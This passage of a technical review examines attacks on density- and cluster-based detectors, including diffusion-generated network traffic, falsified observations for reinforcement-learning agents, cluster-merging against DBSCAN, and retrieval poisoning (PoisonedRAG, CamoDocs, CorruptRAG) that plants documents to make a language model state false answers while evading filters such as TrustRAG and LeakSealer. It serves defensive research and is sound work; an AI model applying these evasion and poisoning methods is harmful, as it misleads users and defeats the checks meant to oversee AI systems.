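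An attacker has less freedom with these features than with pixels. The average, maximum and spread of the gaps come from the same packets, so they must be consistent. The flow must also follow a real protocol and still do what the attacker wants. In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues turned such requirements into rules: an attack must leave categories such as the protocol unchanged, keep every value valid, change related features together, and limit the size of each change. These rules weaken attacks considerably. A C&W attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 91% to zero without the rules, but only to 43% when it followed them and each change was limited to 5% of the feature's range.

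To choose the changeable features without an expert, Kumar and colleagues measured the linear correlation between every pair of features, grouped the ones that vary together, and let the attack alter only those outside the groups. This made 16 of 39 features changeable in one data set, 30 of 77 in another and 27 of 78 in the third.

Weak correlation does not guarantee a valid flow, however. A flow's shortest packet can never be longer than its average packet, even if the two lengths are only weakly correlated across the data. The paper also lists the length of the shortest backward packet as a changeable feature, although the machine at the other end normally sends that packet. The researchers altered lists of features rather than packets and checked only a sample of the results by hand, so they have not shown that an attacker could send traffic with these features.

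An earlier diffusion-based attack, *DiffuPac* (2024), does alter packets, which is harder to do convincingly. Tsujikawa, Takemasa and Koizumi found that diffusion models trained to generate traffic did not preserve the order of packet directions and TCP flags, the markers that open and close a connection.

### How the diffusion model keeps flows realistic

NetDiffuser adds random noise to a flow, and a diffusion model trained on real traffic then removes the noise in small steps. Between steps, the attack slightly shifts the changeable features to push the flow towards a wrong label. Each denoising step tends to pull the flow back towards combinations of values that are common in real traffic, so it is likely to remove unusual changes but can leave more natural ones in place.

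As a group, the resulting flows were much closer to real traffic. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two collections have the same distribution. On one data set, the discrepancy from clean flows was 0.49 for flows altered by FGSM, the one-step attack, and 0.004 when the diffusion model was added.

But this measure compares whole collections, so it would stay low even if every malicious flow turned into a typical benign one and vice versa. According to the paper, denoising starts from pure noise, which would erase the original flow completely. Some information must have survived, because in one test the classifier still gave 97% of the altered flows their original label, and unrelated flows would have matched only about half the time. What survived could be the flow itself or, if the diffusion model was told which class to generate, only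 its class. If only the class survived, the output is a new flow of the same type and may not carry out the original attack.

### MANDA and Artifact

MANDA asks whether a flow's position in the data agrees with the classifier's label. It first spreads known labels from flow to flow, so that near neighbours and members of the same cluster tend to get the same one. This gives a list p of class probabilities based on position, which MANDA compares with the classifier's own list q:

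score = ‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖

The score is 0 if both lists put all the probability on the same class, and 2 − √2, or about 0.59, if they put it on opposite classes. MANDA can therefore flag an adversarial flow even in the middle of a dense malicious cluster, provided that the classifier labels it benign.

A second score measures how close the flow is to the classifier's decision boundary. To compute it, MANDA adds small random noise to the flow many times and records how much the classifier's outputs vary. A logistic regression trained on clean and attacked flows combines the two scores.

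The first score depends on an altered malicious flow staying near other malicious flows. Wang and colleagues argue that if it moved into the benign cluster, it would no longer be an attack. That is true only if the features capture what makes the traffic harmful. Flow statistics mostly describe the size and timing of packets, so a harmful command could travel in a flow with ordinary statistics.

Artifact is the name that both groups use for Feinman's combined density and uncertainty detector, which Kumar and colleagues adapted from images to traffic.

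Wang and colleagues had already compared the two detectors on traffic from NSL-KDD, an older dataset. Against the C&W attack, MANDA reached an AUC of 0.985 and Artifact reached 0.912. At a false positive rate of 5%, MANDA caught 96% of the attacks and Artifact caught 28%.

They also tested what they call an adaptive attack, which moves the flow away from the decision boundary by making the classifier more confident in its wrong answer. As confidence rose, the AUC of the boundary score fell from 0.932 to 0.895, but MANDA's overall AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.980 because a more confident wrong label conflicts more clearly with the flow's position. However, the attack targeted only half of the detector, because they did not try to move flows towards the cluster that matches the wrong label.

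### Detection before and after

Kumar and colleagues used three public collections of benign and malicious traffic. UNSW-NB15 covers nine kinds of attack, CICIDS2017 is a general benchmark, and CICDDoS2019 focuses on attempts to overwhelm a network with traffic. They trained the classifiers on half of the data and the diffusion model on the other half. They attacked four classifiers: two fully connected networks, with one and five hidden layers, and two convolutional networks, with two and three.

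The ordinary attacks were FGSM, PGD and ACG, a many-step attack that chooses its directions by the conjugate gradient method. These are the AUCs for the one-layer classifier, the only one on which the paper reports both detectors:

| Data set and attack | Artifact, ordinary | Artifact, with diffusion | MANDA, ordinary | MANDA, with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, FGSM | 0.9985 | 0.5021 | 0.9181 | 0.7579 |
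| UNSW-NB15, PGD | 0.9996 | 0.4770 | 0.9165 | 0.7578 |
| UNSW-NB15, ACG | 0.9553 | 0.4656 | 0.9040 | 0.7203 |
| CICIDS2017, FGSM | 0.9902 | 0.5254 | 0.8898 | 0.8579 |
| CICIDS2017, PGD | 0.9945 | 0.5373 | 0.8991 | 0.8556 |
| CICIDS2017, ACG | 0.9980 | 0.5259 | 0.9393 | 0.8866 |
| CICDDoS2019, FGSM | 0.9410 | 0.6324 | 0.9928 | 0.9221 |
| CICDDoS2019, PGD | 0.9155 | 0.6662 | 0.9913 | 0.9347 |
| CICDDoS2019, ACG | 0.9666 | 0.6520 | 0.9912 | 0.9717 |

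On two of the three data sets, Artifact dropped from near-perfect detection to little better than guessing. Two of its AUCs on UNSW-NB15 were below 0.5, so it rated the altered flows as slightly more normal than the clean ones.

MANDA's AUC fell much less, by an average of 0.13 across all four classifiers. The average drop was 0.18 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.10 on each of the other two datasets. The AUC rose slightly in one of the 36 comparisons, FGSM against the two-layer convolutional network on CICDDoS2019.

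According to the paper's abstract, NetDiffuser lowers the AUC by at least 0.267 and in some cases by up to 0.534, but the introduction and conclusion give 0.267 as the largest fall for MANDA and 0.534 as the largest for Artifact. "At least" is wrong, since most of the falls for MANDA in the tables are far smaller. The largest is 0.267, for PGD against the five-layer network on UNSW-NB15. For Artifact, the largest fall between two versions of the same attack is 0.523. The figure of 0.534 comes from comparing ordinary PGD with the diffusion version of ACG.

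NetDiffuser's nudges follow only the gradient of the traffic classifier, so the attack was not optimised against either detector. Because it is a fixed attack, the AUCs are not worst-case figures. An attacker who also lowered MANDA's score might push the detector's AUC well below 0.76.

### What else differed between the attacks

Realism may not explain the whole fall, because the comparison changed other things too. The ordinary attacks were unusually crude because Kumar and colleagues let them change a feature by up to 0.3, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which is six times the limit that Wang and colleagues used in their detection tests. Such large changes are easy to spot, which may be why Artifact did so much better on ordinary attacks here than it had on NSL-KDD. Kumar and colleagues themselves point to differences in data preparation and implementation. Their version of MANDA also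 took 1.5 seconds per flow (50 minutes for 2,000 flows), compared with a quarter of a millisecond in the original study, so the two versions may differ in other ways.

The ordinary attacks may also have altered more features. The paper doesn't say whether they were confined to the changeable ones, but its Wasserstein distances, which measure how far values have shifted, suggest that FGSM was not. If these distances are averages over all features, moving 16 of UNSW-NB15's 39 features by 0.3 could produce a distance of at most 0.12, and the reported distance for FGSM is 0.15.

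The biggest difference is that the diffusion versions fooled the classifier much less often. The next table gives the classifier's accuracy under both versions of FGSM, before and after MANDA removed the flows it flagged as adversarial.

| Data set and classifier | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, filtered | With diffusion | With diffusion, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, one layer | 89.1% | 16.4% | 62.2% | 65.7% | 46.8% |
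| CICIDS2017, one layer | 95.3% | 5.6% | 71.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| CICDDoS2019, one layer | 99.8% | 1.3% | 84.2% | 94.9% | 82.8% |
| CICDDoS2019, five layers | 99.8% | 66.0% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 64.4% |

Kumar and colleagues regard the milder damage as an advantage, because a sudden collapse in accuracy would alert the operator. But an operator can't measure accuracy without knowing the true labels, and the attack fails for any malicious flow that is labeled correctly.

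Failed attacks may also account for part of the fall in MANDA's AUC. MANDA mainly detects a mismatch between label and position, which a flow that keeps its correct label may not have. If MANDA ranked every attacked flow with a wrong label above all clean flows and could not distinguish the other attacked flows from clean ones, its AUC would be 1 − A/2, where A is the classifier's accuracy under attack. For the one-layer network on UNSW-NB15, this formula gives 0.918 for ordinary FGSM, which matches the reported value, and 0.671 for the diffusion version, which is below the reported 0.758.

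The same assumption fails on CICDDoS2019, where it implies an AUC of 0.525 for the diffusion version, but MANDA scored 0.922. Either MANDA flagged many altered flows that had not fooled the classifier, or the paper's AUC excludes failed attacks, as Wang and colleagues' did. Separate AUCs for successful and failed attacks would show which explanation is correct.

The paper's attack success rate is harder still to interpret, because it is the relative drop in accuracy after filtering. Against the five-layer network on CICDDoS2019, the diffusion version of FGSM scores 35.5% and the ordinary version 5.6%, a difference of 29.93 percentage points, which is the 29.93% in the paper's abstract. Yet before filtering, the classifier mislabelled only 2.6% of the diffusion-altered flows, so at most 2.6% can have both been mislabelled and passed the filter.

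The success rate rose to 35.5% only because accuracy on the remaining traffic fell to 64.4%, which means MANDA must have discarded at least 95% of the correctly labelled flows. If the paper calculated accuracy as it describes, most of the "success" in this case comes from the filter removing those flows. On UNSW-NB15, where the classifier mislabelled 34% of the diffusion-altered flows before filtering, there is more room for a real advantage, but the paper doesn't report how many of those flows got past MANDA.

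### Defenders who report success

Two studies from 2025 report that detectors caught generated attacks almost perfectly. In neither did the attacker adapt to the detector.

*Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks* tests an intrusion detection system for drones against a GAN conditioned on the type of attack. The generator alters records of known attacks so that the system labels them benign. Training uses a discriminator and a penalty on distance from benign records to keep the altered records realistic. When each feature changed by at most 0.04, a classifier that had made no errors on the unaltered test data labeled nearly all the altered records benign.

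The defender's detector is a conditional variational autoencoder, which estimates how probable a record is given its class. It reached an AUC of about 0.99, while a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance did worse. The attacker did not use the autoencoder's score in training. The attacker chose the number of refinement steps so that the altered records lay about as far from the originals as records with random noise added. This distance is a much simpler measure than the autoencoder's estimate.

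The AUC is also unusual because it measures how well the detector distinguishes altered attacks from attack records with random noise added, which stand in for harmless but unfamiliar data. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1, so it was typically much larger than a change limited to 0.04, and the detector may have been picking up little more than this difference in size. A high AUC could even mean that the altered attacks looked more normal than the noisy records. The study doesn't report an AUC for distinguishing altered attacks from normal flight data, which is what an operator would need.

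In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks Using Enhanced Density Metrics*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2025) used two of the same datasets as NetDiffuser, CICIDS2017 and CICDDoS2019. Their detector finds a flow's k nearest neighbours in known traffic and weights each by 1/(1 + d), where d is its distance from the flow, so closer neighbours count more. It flags flows that score below 0.9.

The published formula can't be quite what they used, because it divides the sum by the number of known flows instead of by k. A flow with a few dozen neighbours among thousands of known flows would always score close to zero. Dividing by k would make more sense, and a flow would then pass if its neighbours were typically within about 0.11 of it.

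Nguyen and colleagues report AUCs of 0.981 on CICIDS2017 and 0.999 on CICDDoS2019, while Artifact reached only about 0.53 and 0.65 against NetDiffuser on the same datasets. But the attacks were very different. Nguyen and colleagues generated theirs with CTGAN, a GAN that learns to imitate tables of data. CTGAN was not trained to fool a classifier or raise the density score, so its output is synthetic traffic rather than adversarial input in the usual sense.

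Besides the density score, the system uses an expert, who labels the flagged flows, and a neural network, which learns from those labels. The study gives results only for the whole system, so the density score's own detection rate is unknown.

The paper does not state a false positive rate, but it can be calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks that the system finds. On CICIDS2017, accuracy was 91.2%, precision 91.0% and recall 96.8%. These figures imply that about 68% of the test flows were malicious and that the system raised false alarms on about 21% of the benign ones. On CICDDoS2019, the same calculation gives a false positive rate of 0.2%.

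The results for the four rival models are stranger, because their accuracy on the CTGAN traffic was between 10% and 19%, far below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. Reversing every answer of the best rival on CICIDS2017 would have raised its accuracy from 18% to 82%. Imitating real traffic should not make a classifier wrong so consistently, so a mistake in the labels is a plausible explanation. The rivals' figures on CICIDS2017 also imply that 52% to 54% of their test flows were malicious, compared with 68% for the new system, so the rivals and the new system were apparently tested on different mixes of traffic.

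### False observations shown to an agent

A diffusion model can also produce an entirely normal input that causes harm because it is false. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on agents that learn by trial and error to play video games or drive a simulated car. The attacker replaces the images the agent sees. In one example, the attacker removes the pedestrians from a crossing, and the car drives on.

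An empty crossing is an ordinary sight, so a detector that measures how normal a single image looks will find little unusual in it. The agent reads the image correctly and responds sensibly to it, but the image doesn't show the real scene.

The SHIFT attack generates each image from the preceding ones and steers it towards actions that the agent itself estimates to be poor. SHIFT-O continues from what really happened, while SHIFT-I continues from the false images that the agent has already seen, which builds up a consistent imaginary history. In the game Freeway, an undefended agent scored 34.1 without an attack. An agent with a diffusion-based defence scored 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I, but at least 26.8 under each of nine other attacks.

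Sun and colleagues adapted the attack to one kind of detector, an autoencoder trained on clean images. The autoencoder reconstructs normal images well and abnormal ones badly, and SHIFT directly lowers this reconstruction error as it generates each image. The error was about 1.0 for both versions of SHIFT and between 3.5 and 9.3 for the other attacks. This comparison favors SHIFT, which was designed to lower the error, and the figures don't give a detection rate because the paper sets no alarm threshold.

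SHIFT was not optimised against the other three detectors. Two of them look for unusual changes from one image to the next. Each caught five of the nine other attacks in Freeway but missed SHIFT. They also missed an attack that only rotates the image by one degree, so they were not very hard to evade.

The third, DIRE, looks for signs that a diffusion model made an image. It flagged 95% to 98% of ordinary diffusion images but only 3% to 5% of those from SHIFT. DIRE relies on a diffusion model reconstructing its own images unusually well, and Sun and colleagues suspect that steering the images towards bad actions makes the reconstruction worse. They don't report how many real images DIRE flagged. If that was also around 4%, DIRE could not tell SHIFT's images from real ones.

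Comparing an image with the real scene may work better than checking how normal the image looks. SHIFT-O can make an object vanish abruptly, which a detector with enough information about the scene might detect. SHIFT-I avoids such abrupt changes, but its imaginary history drifts away from the real one. Sun and colleagues note that a single true image could expose the attack if the agent received it in time.

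## Attackers who control many points: merged clusters and scattered documents

Most of the attacks described so far alter one input at a time, and the detector compares each input with data that the attacker cannot change. Many collections, however, are open to anyone who uploads an app, edits a wiki page or sends a message to a chatbot, so attackers can change the density that a detector measures when it clusters them. They can fill the gap between two clusters to merge them, or spread out a suspicious group until it looks ordinary.

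### Joining two clusters with a chain

DBSCAN grows clusters by chaining core points. *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit* (Crussell and Kegelmeyer, 2015) shows how an attacker can use this to merge clusters. Suppose the five-point example, with eps 0.15 and minPts 3, had a second cluster next to the first, at 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. Adding points at 1.45, 1.6, 1.75 and 1.9 joins the two clusters. Each new point has a neighbour on either side, which makes it a core point, so the isolation rule flags none of them.

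The number of points the attacker needs depends on the width of the gap relative to eps. It does not depend directly on the number of dimensions, because the chain only has to be one point wide. But the attacker has to build real inputs whose features fall in the right places.

Crussell and Kegelmeyer targeted AnDarwin, a tool that looks for plagiarism among Android apps and had collected 265,000 of them from 17 app markets. AnDarwin describes each app as a set of code features and clusters apps with similar sets. If a cluster contains apps by more than one author, at least one of the authors has probably copied. A chain that merges two honest clusters therefore makes innocent authors look like plagiarists. They call this a "confidence attack" because the false alarms waste the defender's time and may lead the defender to abandon the tool.

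AnDarwin measures Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two apps share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Two apps are neighbours if their similarity is at least T. Take two apps of equal size with no features in common, and build a chain in which each app swaps a share x of the first app's features for features of the second. Neighbouring apps in the chain then have a similarity of (1 − x)/(1 + x). Setting this equal to T gives x = (1 − T)/(1 + T), so the chain takes 1/x steps and the number of added apps is

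(1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

Two added apps are enough when T is 0.5 and minPts is at most 3. At higher minPts, each app needs more neighbours on both sides, so the steps must be shorter. In their supplementary material, Crussell and Kegelmeyer replace T in the formula with its k-th root, where k = (minPts − 1)/2. The table gives the results, rounded up.

| Similarity threshold T | minPts 3 | minPts 5 | minPts 11 |
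|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37 | 94 |

The attacker may need up to 2 × minPts more apps to ensure that both ends of the chain are core points. If one of the original apps is much smaller than the other, the attacker first has to build up to the larger size. Each extra app can be 1/T times the size of the last, so when T is 0.5, an eightfold difference takes about three steps.

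Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested the attack on 273 randomly chosen clusters containing 1,394 apps. Even a few merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. Raising T or minPts makes the attack harder, but it also makes the tool miss more plagiarism.

They proposed a clean-up step instead, in which a classifier learns to recognise the added points from measures of how unusual each point is, then removes them. A classifier trained on data with as few as five simulated merges restored accuracy almost completely. The clean-up was less stable after many merges if the attacker started with the clusters that held the most original apps. In these tests, the classifier had trained on the same merging strategy the attacker used, and the attacker did not try to make the added apps look less unusual.

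An attacker could also use a chain to evade the isolation rule. In the five-point example, 24 added points would connect the isolated point at 5.0 to the cluster. Adding two near-copies at 5.0 would take fewer points, since the three points there would form a separate cluster. A chain is therefore worthwhile only if the detector also flags new clusters. Neither method works if the detector compares new inputs with a fixed set of clean data.

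### One altered point that moves others

An attacker may not need to add any points. In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) changed a single point and caused other, unaltered points to switch clusters.

The attack starts with the point in one cluster that lies closest to the centre of the other. It tries many small changes to that point, reruns the clustering each time, and keeps the change that moves the most points to the other cluster. The attacker has to see the resulting clusters but does not need to know the algorithm. The attack limits the change so that at least 10% of the data is more unusual than the altered point.

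The two algorithms tested were K-means and Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the pair of clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters. The counts of points that switched clusters include the altered point.

| Data | Algorithm | Cluster sizes | Points that switched | Points more unusual than the altered one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit images, 4s to 1s | Ward | 181 and 182 | 24 | 10% |
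| Small digit images, 9s to 8s | Ward | 164 and 190 | 21 | 29% |
| MNIST, 4s to 1s | Ward | 192 and 208 | 11 | 49% |
| MNIST, 3s to 2s | Ward | 176 and 224 | 2 | 83% |
| Wheat kernels | K-means | 79 and 61 | 2 | 28% |
| Hand postures | K-means | 209 and 191 | 5 | 27% |

The measure of unusualness scores each feature separately, so an image can pass if every pixel has an ordinary value, even if no normal image combines those values. A detector that measures distance over all the pixels might still flag it.

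The study did not include DBSCAN, but a single point can also greatly change DBSCAN's clusters. In the five-point example, moving the point at 1.1 to 1.04 leaves every point with fewer than three neighbours, so DBSCAN labels the whole cluster as noise and the isolation rule flags all of it. In a large, dense cluster, one point would usually affect only the edges.

### TrustRAG's search for tight groups

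An attacker who plants documents is a more current example of one who controls several points. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever computes an embedding for the user's question and for every document in a collection. It then gives the language model the documents, often five, whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. To plant a false answer, an attacker needs documents that rank among those five and lead the model to state that answer.

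PoisonedRAG, a widely studied attack, puts the question at the start of each planted document. This makes the retriever likely to pick the planted documents, but it also makes them even more alike. TrustRAG, the K-means filter by Zhou and colleagues, measures how alike the documents in a group are by cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.85. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. A second check, on overlapping wording, keeps the filter from discarding a genuine document just because it shares a group with a planted one.

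In a further stage, the language model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining documents and decides which to believe. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

| Planted documents per question | No defence | Tight-group filter only | Filter and knowledge check |
|---|---|---|---|
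| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |

The filter works well against several planted documents but not against one, because a single document can't form a cluster. Zhou and colleagues accept this limitation and rely on the knowledge check to handle single documents.

The filter also has a high false positive rate. When no documents were planted, it removed between 12% and 33% of the retrieved documents, depending on the question set and the embedding model. Without the check on wording, it removed about half, because K-means always produces two groups and the filter removes the tighter one.

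Zhou and colleagues also tested more varied documents, using different prompts to make them differ in meaning, logic and style. With two to five planted documents, the attack succeeded 5% to 9% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% for the original documents. They regard these results as a sign of robustness. However, the varied documents were not optimised to lie far apart, and the figures are for both stages together, so the knowledge check may have stopped attacks that the filter missed.

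*SeCon-RAG* (2025) also uses K-means to remove documents that cluster too tightly, and adds a filter based on meaning. Its clustering step depends on the same assumption that planted documents lie close together.

### Why scattering works

A rule that looks for tight groups gives the attacker an obvious way out, which is to make the planted documents differ from one another as much as genuine ones do. The limit is that they must all stay close enough to the question for the retriever to pick them. In *CamoDocs*, Jung and colleagues express this limit with an identity:

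mean squared distance to the question = mean squared distance to the documents' own centre + squared distance from that centre to the question

The spread of the planted documents can never exceed their mean squared distance from the question, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions they can still be far from one another. For example, if ten documents lie at distance d from the question in ten perpendicular directions, they are 1.41d from one another, and their spread is 90% of the maximum. The limit does not help the defender tell planted documents from genuine ones, because genuine documents also have to be close to the question.

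CamoDocs leaves the question out of its planted documents, mixes false text with harmless text, and changes words to spread the documents' embeddings further apart. The attacker measures this spread with a public embedding model and needs no access to the victim's model. Jung and colleagues planted ten documents for each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one text. In each run, the planted documents made up 0.019% of a collection of 5.2 million texts.

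Against TrustRAG with Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 29.10% of the time. With the false documents alone, the success rate was 8.7%. Mixing in harmless text and cutting the documents into pieces raised it to 11.5%. Optimised word changes raised it further to 28.7%, whereas random word changes raised it to only 16.3%. A last step that favours more fluent words added the remaining 0.4 percentage points.

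This is because the optimised changes made the documents' embeddings less similar. Their average cosine similarity was 0.90 after random changes, above the 0.88 threshold that Jung and colleagues used for TrustRAG, and 0.84 after optimised changes, just below it.

The improvement over older attacks was much smaller on the other two question sets. CorruptRAG, a rival attack, plants a single short document that presents the false answer as updated information.

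| Attack on Llama-3.1-8B with TrustRAG | Documents per question | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 10 | 8.2% | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 30.0% | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| CamoDocs | 10 | 29.1% | 9.1% | 15.6% |

Planting one document thus evaded TrustRAG at least as well as scattering ten. CorruptRAG's success on HotpotQA fell from 30.0% to 8.3% when Jung and colleagues planted ten of its documents per question, because the ten formed a tight group. A simple filter for copied questions also cut CorruptRAG's success to 5.5%, because its document contains the question. The same filter hardly affected CamoDocs, which still succeeded 75.2% of the time.

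Adding the question back to the CamoDocs documents raised their success against several other defences, especially on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, but the filter for copied questions then caught them. The word changes also leave the text visibly garbled, even with the step that favours fluent words, so a human reader would probably notice.

### DBSCAN in place of K-means

Jung and colleagues also replaced K-means with DBSCAN and repeated the HotpotQA test at six values of eps. This variant still used the tight-cluster rule, so it left noise points alone.

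| eps | Documents labelled noise | Average similarity within clusters | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | no clusters | 37.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.6 | 99.90% | 0.43 | 39.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.80% | 0.38 | 37.6% | 31.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.40% | 0.27 | 38.5% | 31.7% |
| 0.9 | 98.69% | 0.20 | 38.0% | 30.6% |
| 1.0 | 94.77% | 0.06 | 39.1% | 31.3% |

The attack did better against DBSCAN at every eps than against K-means, and the differences between the rows are small enough to be due to chance. DBSCAN found almost no clusters, and the few it found were far too loose to reach the threshold, so the filter removed nothing.

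This lets us estimate how much each stage of TrustRAG contributes. CamoDocs succeeded about 75% of the time when a filter let nearly all its documents through. With DBSCAN in place of K-means, only the knowledge check still worked, and the attack succeeded about 38% of the time. Using K-means lowered that by another 9 points, to 29%. Most of TrustRAG's protection against this attack therefore comes from what the language model already knows rather than from clustering.

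Jung and colleagues conclude that scattering makes density-based detection significantly harder. They may be right, but their DBSCAN settings look wrong for the task. The planted documents had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, which is a cosine distance of 0.16. If eps refers to cosine distance, most of them should have been neighbours even with eps set to 0.5. If it refers to the straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1, they were typically about 0.56 apart and should have been neighbours with eps set to 0.7.

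One possible explanation is that minPts was too high. With five retrieved documents and minPts at 5, a common software default, a cluster can form only if one document has all four others within eps. The paper gives neither minPts nor the distance measure for this test. Another possibility is that DBSCAN received embeddings on a different scale. Testing the same variant against PoisonedRAG would show whether the variant can detect even a tight group, but the published results cover only CamoDocs.

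### Using both alarm rules

A filter could apply both rules, removing tight groups and isolated documents. The rules complement each other to some extent. When Jung and colleagues used an isolation forest to drop the two most unusual of the five retrieved documents, CorruptRAG's single document succeeded 53% of the time on HotpotQA. The isolation forest didn't help against CamoDocs, which succeeded 76% of the time. If most of the five documents are planted, the genuine ones may well be the most unusual.

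Neither study tested the combination, but its false positive rate is easy to estimate. The isolation forest always drops two documents out of five, so it removes 40% when nothing is planted. TrustRAG removed 12.8% of the retrieved documents on HotpotQA without an attack. Together they would remove between 40% and 53%, depending on how much their choices overlap. If the isolation rule used DBSCAN's labels from the table above, it alone would remove at least 95% of the documents, which is almost the same as turning retrieval off.

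A less strict isolation rule would flag fewer genuine documents. Two rules that each flag 5% of genuine documents together flag between 5% and 10%, so keeping the total at 5% could require making both less strict.

These false alarms do more harm when the language model can't answer without the documents. Llama-3.1-8B answered 49.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly with retrieval, 43.7% with TrustRAG and 37.2% with no documents. Jung and colleagues also used NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have learned about in training. Accuracy there was 29.1% with retrieval, 5.8% with TrustRAG and 3.3% with no documents. TrustRAG had removed 91% of the retrieved articles, although none were planted. Genuine articles about the same events probably resemble each other closely enough for the tight-cluster rule to flag them as an attack.

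Changing the threshold did not solve this. At 0.99, the most permissive value tested, TrustRAG still removed 64% of the genuine NeoQA articles, and accuracy was 12.6%. Tightening the threshold from 0.88 to 0.80 cut CamoDocs's success on NeoQA from 23% to 11.5%, but at 0.80 the system answered fewer than 5% of questions correctly without an attack.

Even a well-tuned combination would have to accept documents that are neither unusually close together nor unusually far apart, since most genuine documents are spaced that way. The attacker would then aim for this middle range, just as one could aim for an ordinary likelihood against a PixelCNN detector with two thresholds. The second rule would mainly stop attackers from scattering their documents too far, and CamoDocs's documents were already closer to genuine ones than the three rival attacks' documents were.

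### Clusters that guide a human reviewer

*LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025) uses density-based clustering to search past conversations with a language model for prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the model's instructions, and for leaks of personal information. HDBSCAN, the variant that needs no eps, groups similar conversations. LeakSealer does not treat tight clusters or isolated points as suspicious in themselves, so a person judges every outlier and a few typical examples from each cluster. The verdict on those examples is applied to their whole cluster. A classifier trained on these labels then checks new conversations.

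The table gives the classifier's precision and recall on conversations that it had not seen.

| Data set | Conversations | Precision | Recall | Llama Guard 3, precision | Llama Guard 3, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 10,166 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Leaks of personal information | 1,048 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI moderation data | 1,680 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

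Llama Guard 3 is a language model that screens conversations for unsafe content. LeakSealer found far more of the unsafe conversations on the first two data sets and did slightly worse on the third. The comparison favours LeakSealer, because its classifier was trained on 80% of each data set, while Llama Guard received only a description of the task. The evaluation also used the data sets' labels in place of a human reviewer's judgments, so LeakSealer's results don't include the effect of reviewer mistakes.

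Two of the three data sets measure toxic content rather than prompt injection. The false positive rate was about 1% on ToxicChat, where 8% of the conversations were unsafe. On the leak data, the reported accuracy, precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 13%.

Panebianco and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about LeakSealer. They assume that the attacker cannot see or influence the stored conversations. But the attacker is a user, so their own conversations are stored too. The researchers also suggest updating LeakSealer by clustering recent conversations again, so an attacker who sends many messages could influence the clusters.

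An attacker would naturally target a large cluster. In one example report on ToxicChat, 22 clusters held 4,690 conversations and another 393 were outliers. The largest cluster had 2,048 members, so the verdict on a few typical examples decided 2,048 labels. An attacker could try to join harmful conversations to a harmless cluster of that size, as Crussell and Kegelmeyer joined clusters of apps. Villani, Lazzaro and Cinà developed Sonic, a poisoning attack on the HDBSCAN family of algorithms, but the LeakSealer study does not include an attack of this kind.

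## Neighbour-based and kernel detectors tested by informed attackers

Most of the detectors described so far were tested against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. A few teams have attacked their own neighbour-based or kernel detectors before publishing them, and their results are the strongest current evidence for the density approach. Such tests can still be too weak, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by bypassing thirteen published defences that had already been tested against adaptive attacks.

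### Pursuing two goals without a weight

The usual adaptive attack minimises a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detection score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, observed that minimising this sum often achieves one goal by more than necessary and misses the other. The attack may use its allowed change to make an input look far more normal than the detector requires, while the classifier still labels the input correctly. They call this "perturbation waste". The best weight can also change during the search, so there may be no single value that works throughout.

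Suppose an attacker can change two numbers, u and v, which both start at 0, and the total change √(u² + v²) may not exceed 1.5. The classifier gives a wrong answer once u reaches 1. The detector raises an alarm if its score, u − v, is above 0. The attacker therefore needs u ≥ 1 and v ≥ u.

The attacker minimises −u + λ(u − v), where λ is the weight on the detector. The search moves in a straight line until it reaches the limit.

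| Weight λ | Final u and v | Classifier fooled? | Detection score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25, 0.83 | yes | 0.42 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1.06, 1.06 | yes | 0 | no |
| 0.6 | 0.83, 1.25 | no | −0.42 | no |

Only weights between 0.50 and about 0.53 succeed, and an attacker wouldn't know this in advance.

At each step, the selective method of Bryniarski and colleagues moves the input towards a wrong answer if the classifier is not yet fooled, and otherwise lowers the detection score. It needs no weight because each step pursues only one of these goals. In the example, with steps of length 0.1, the search first raises u to 1. It then zigzags, because each step that lowers the score also lowers u a little, and the next step has to restore it. After 36 steps it reaches u = 1.04 and v = 1.06, which fools the classifier without raising an alarm.

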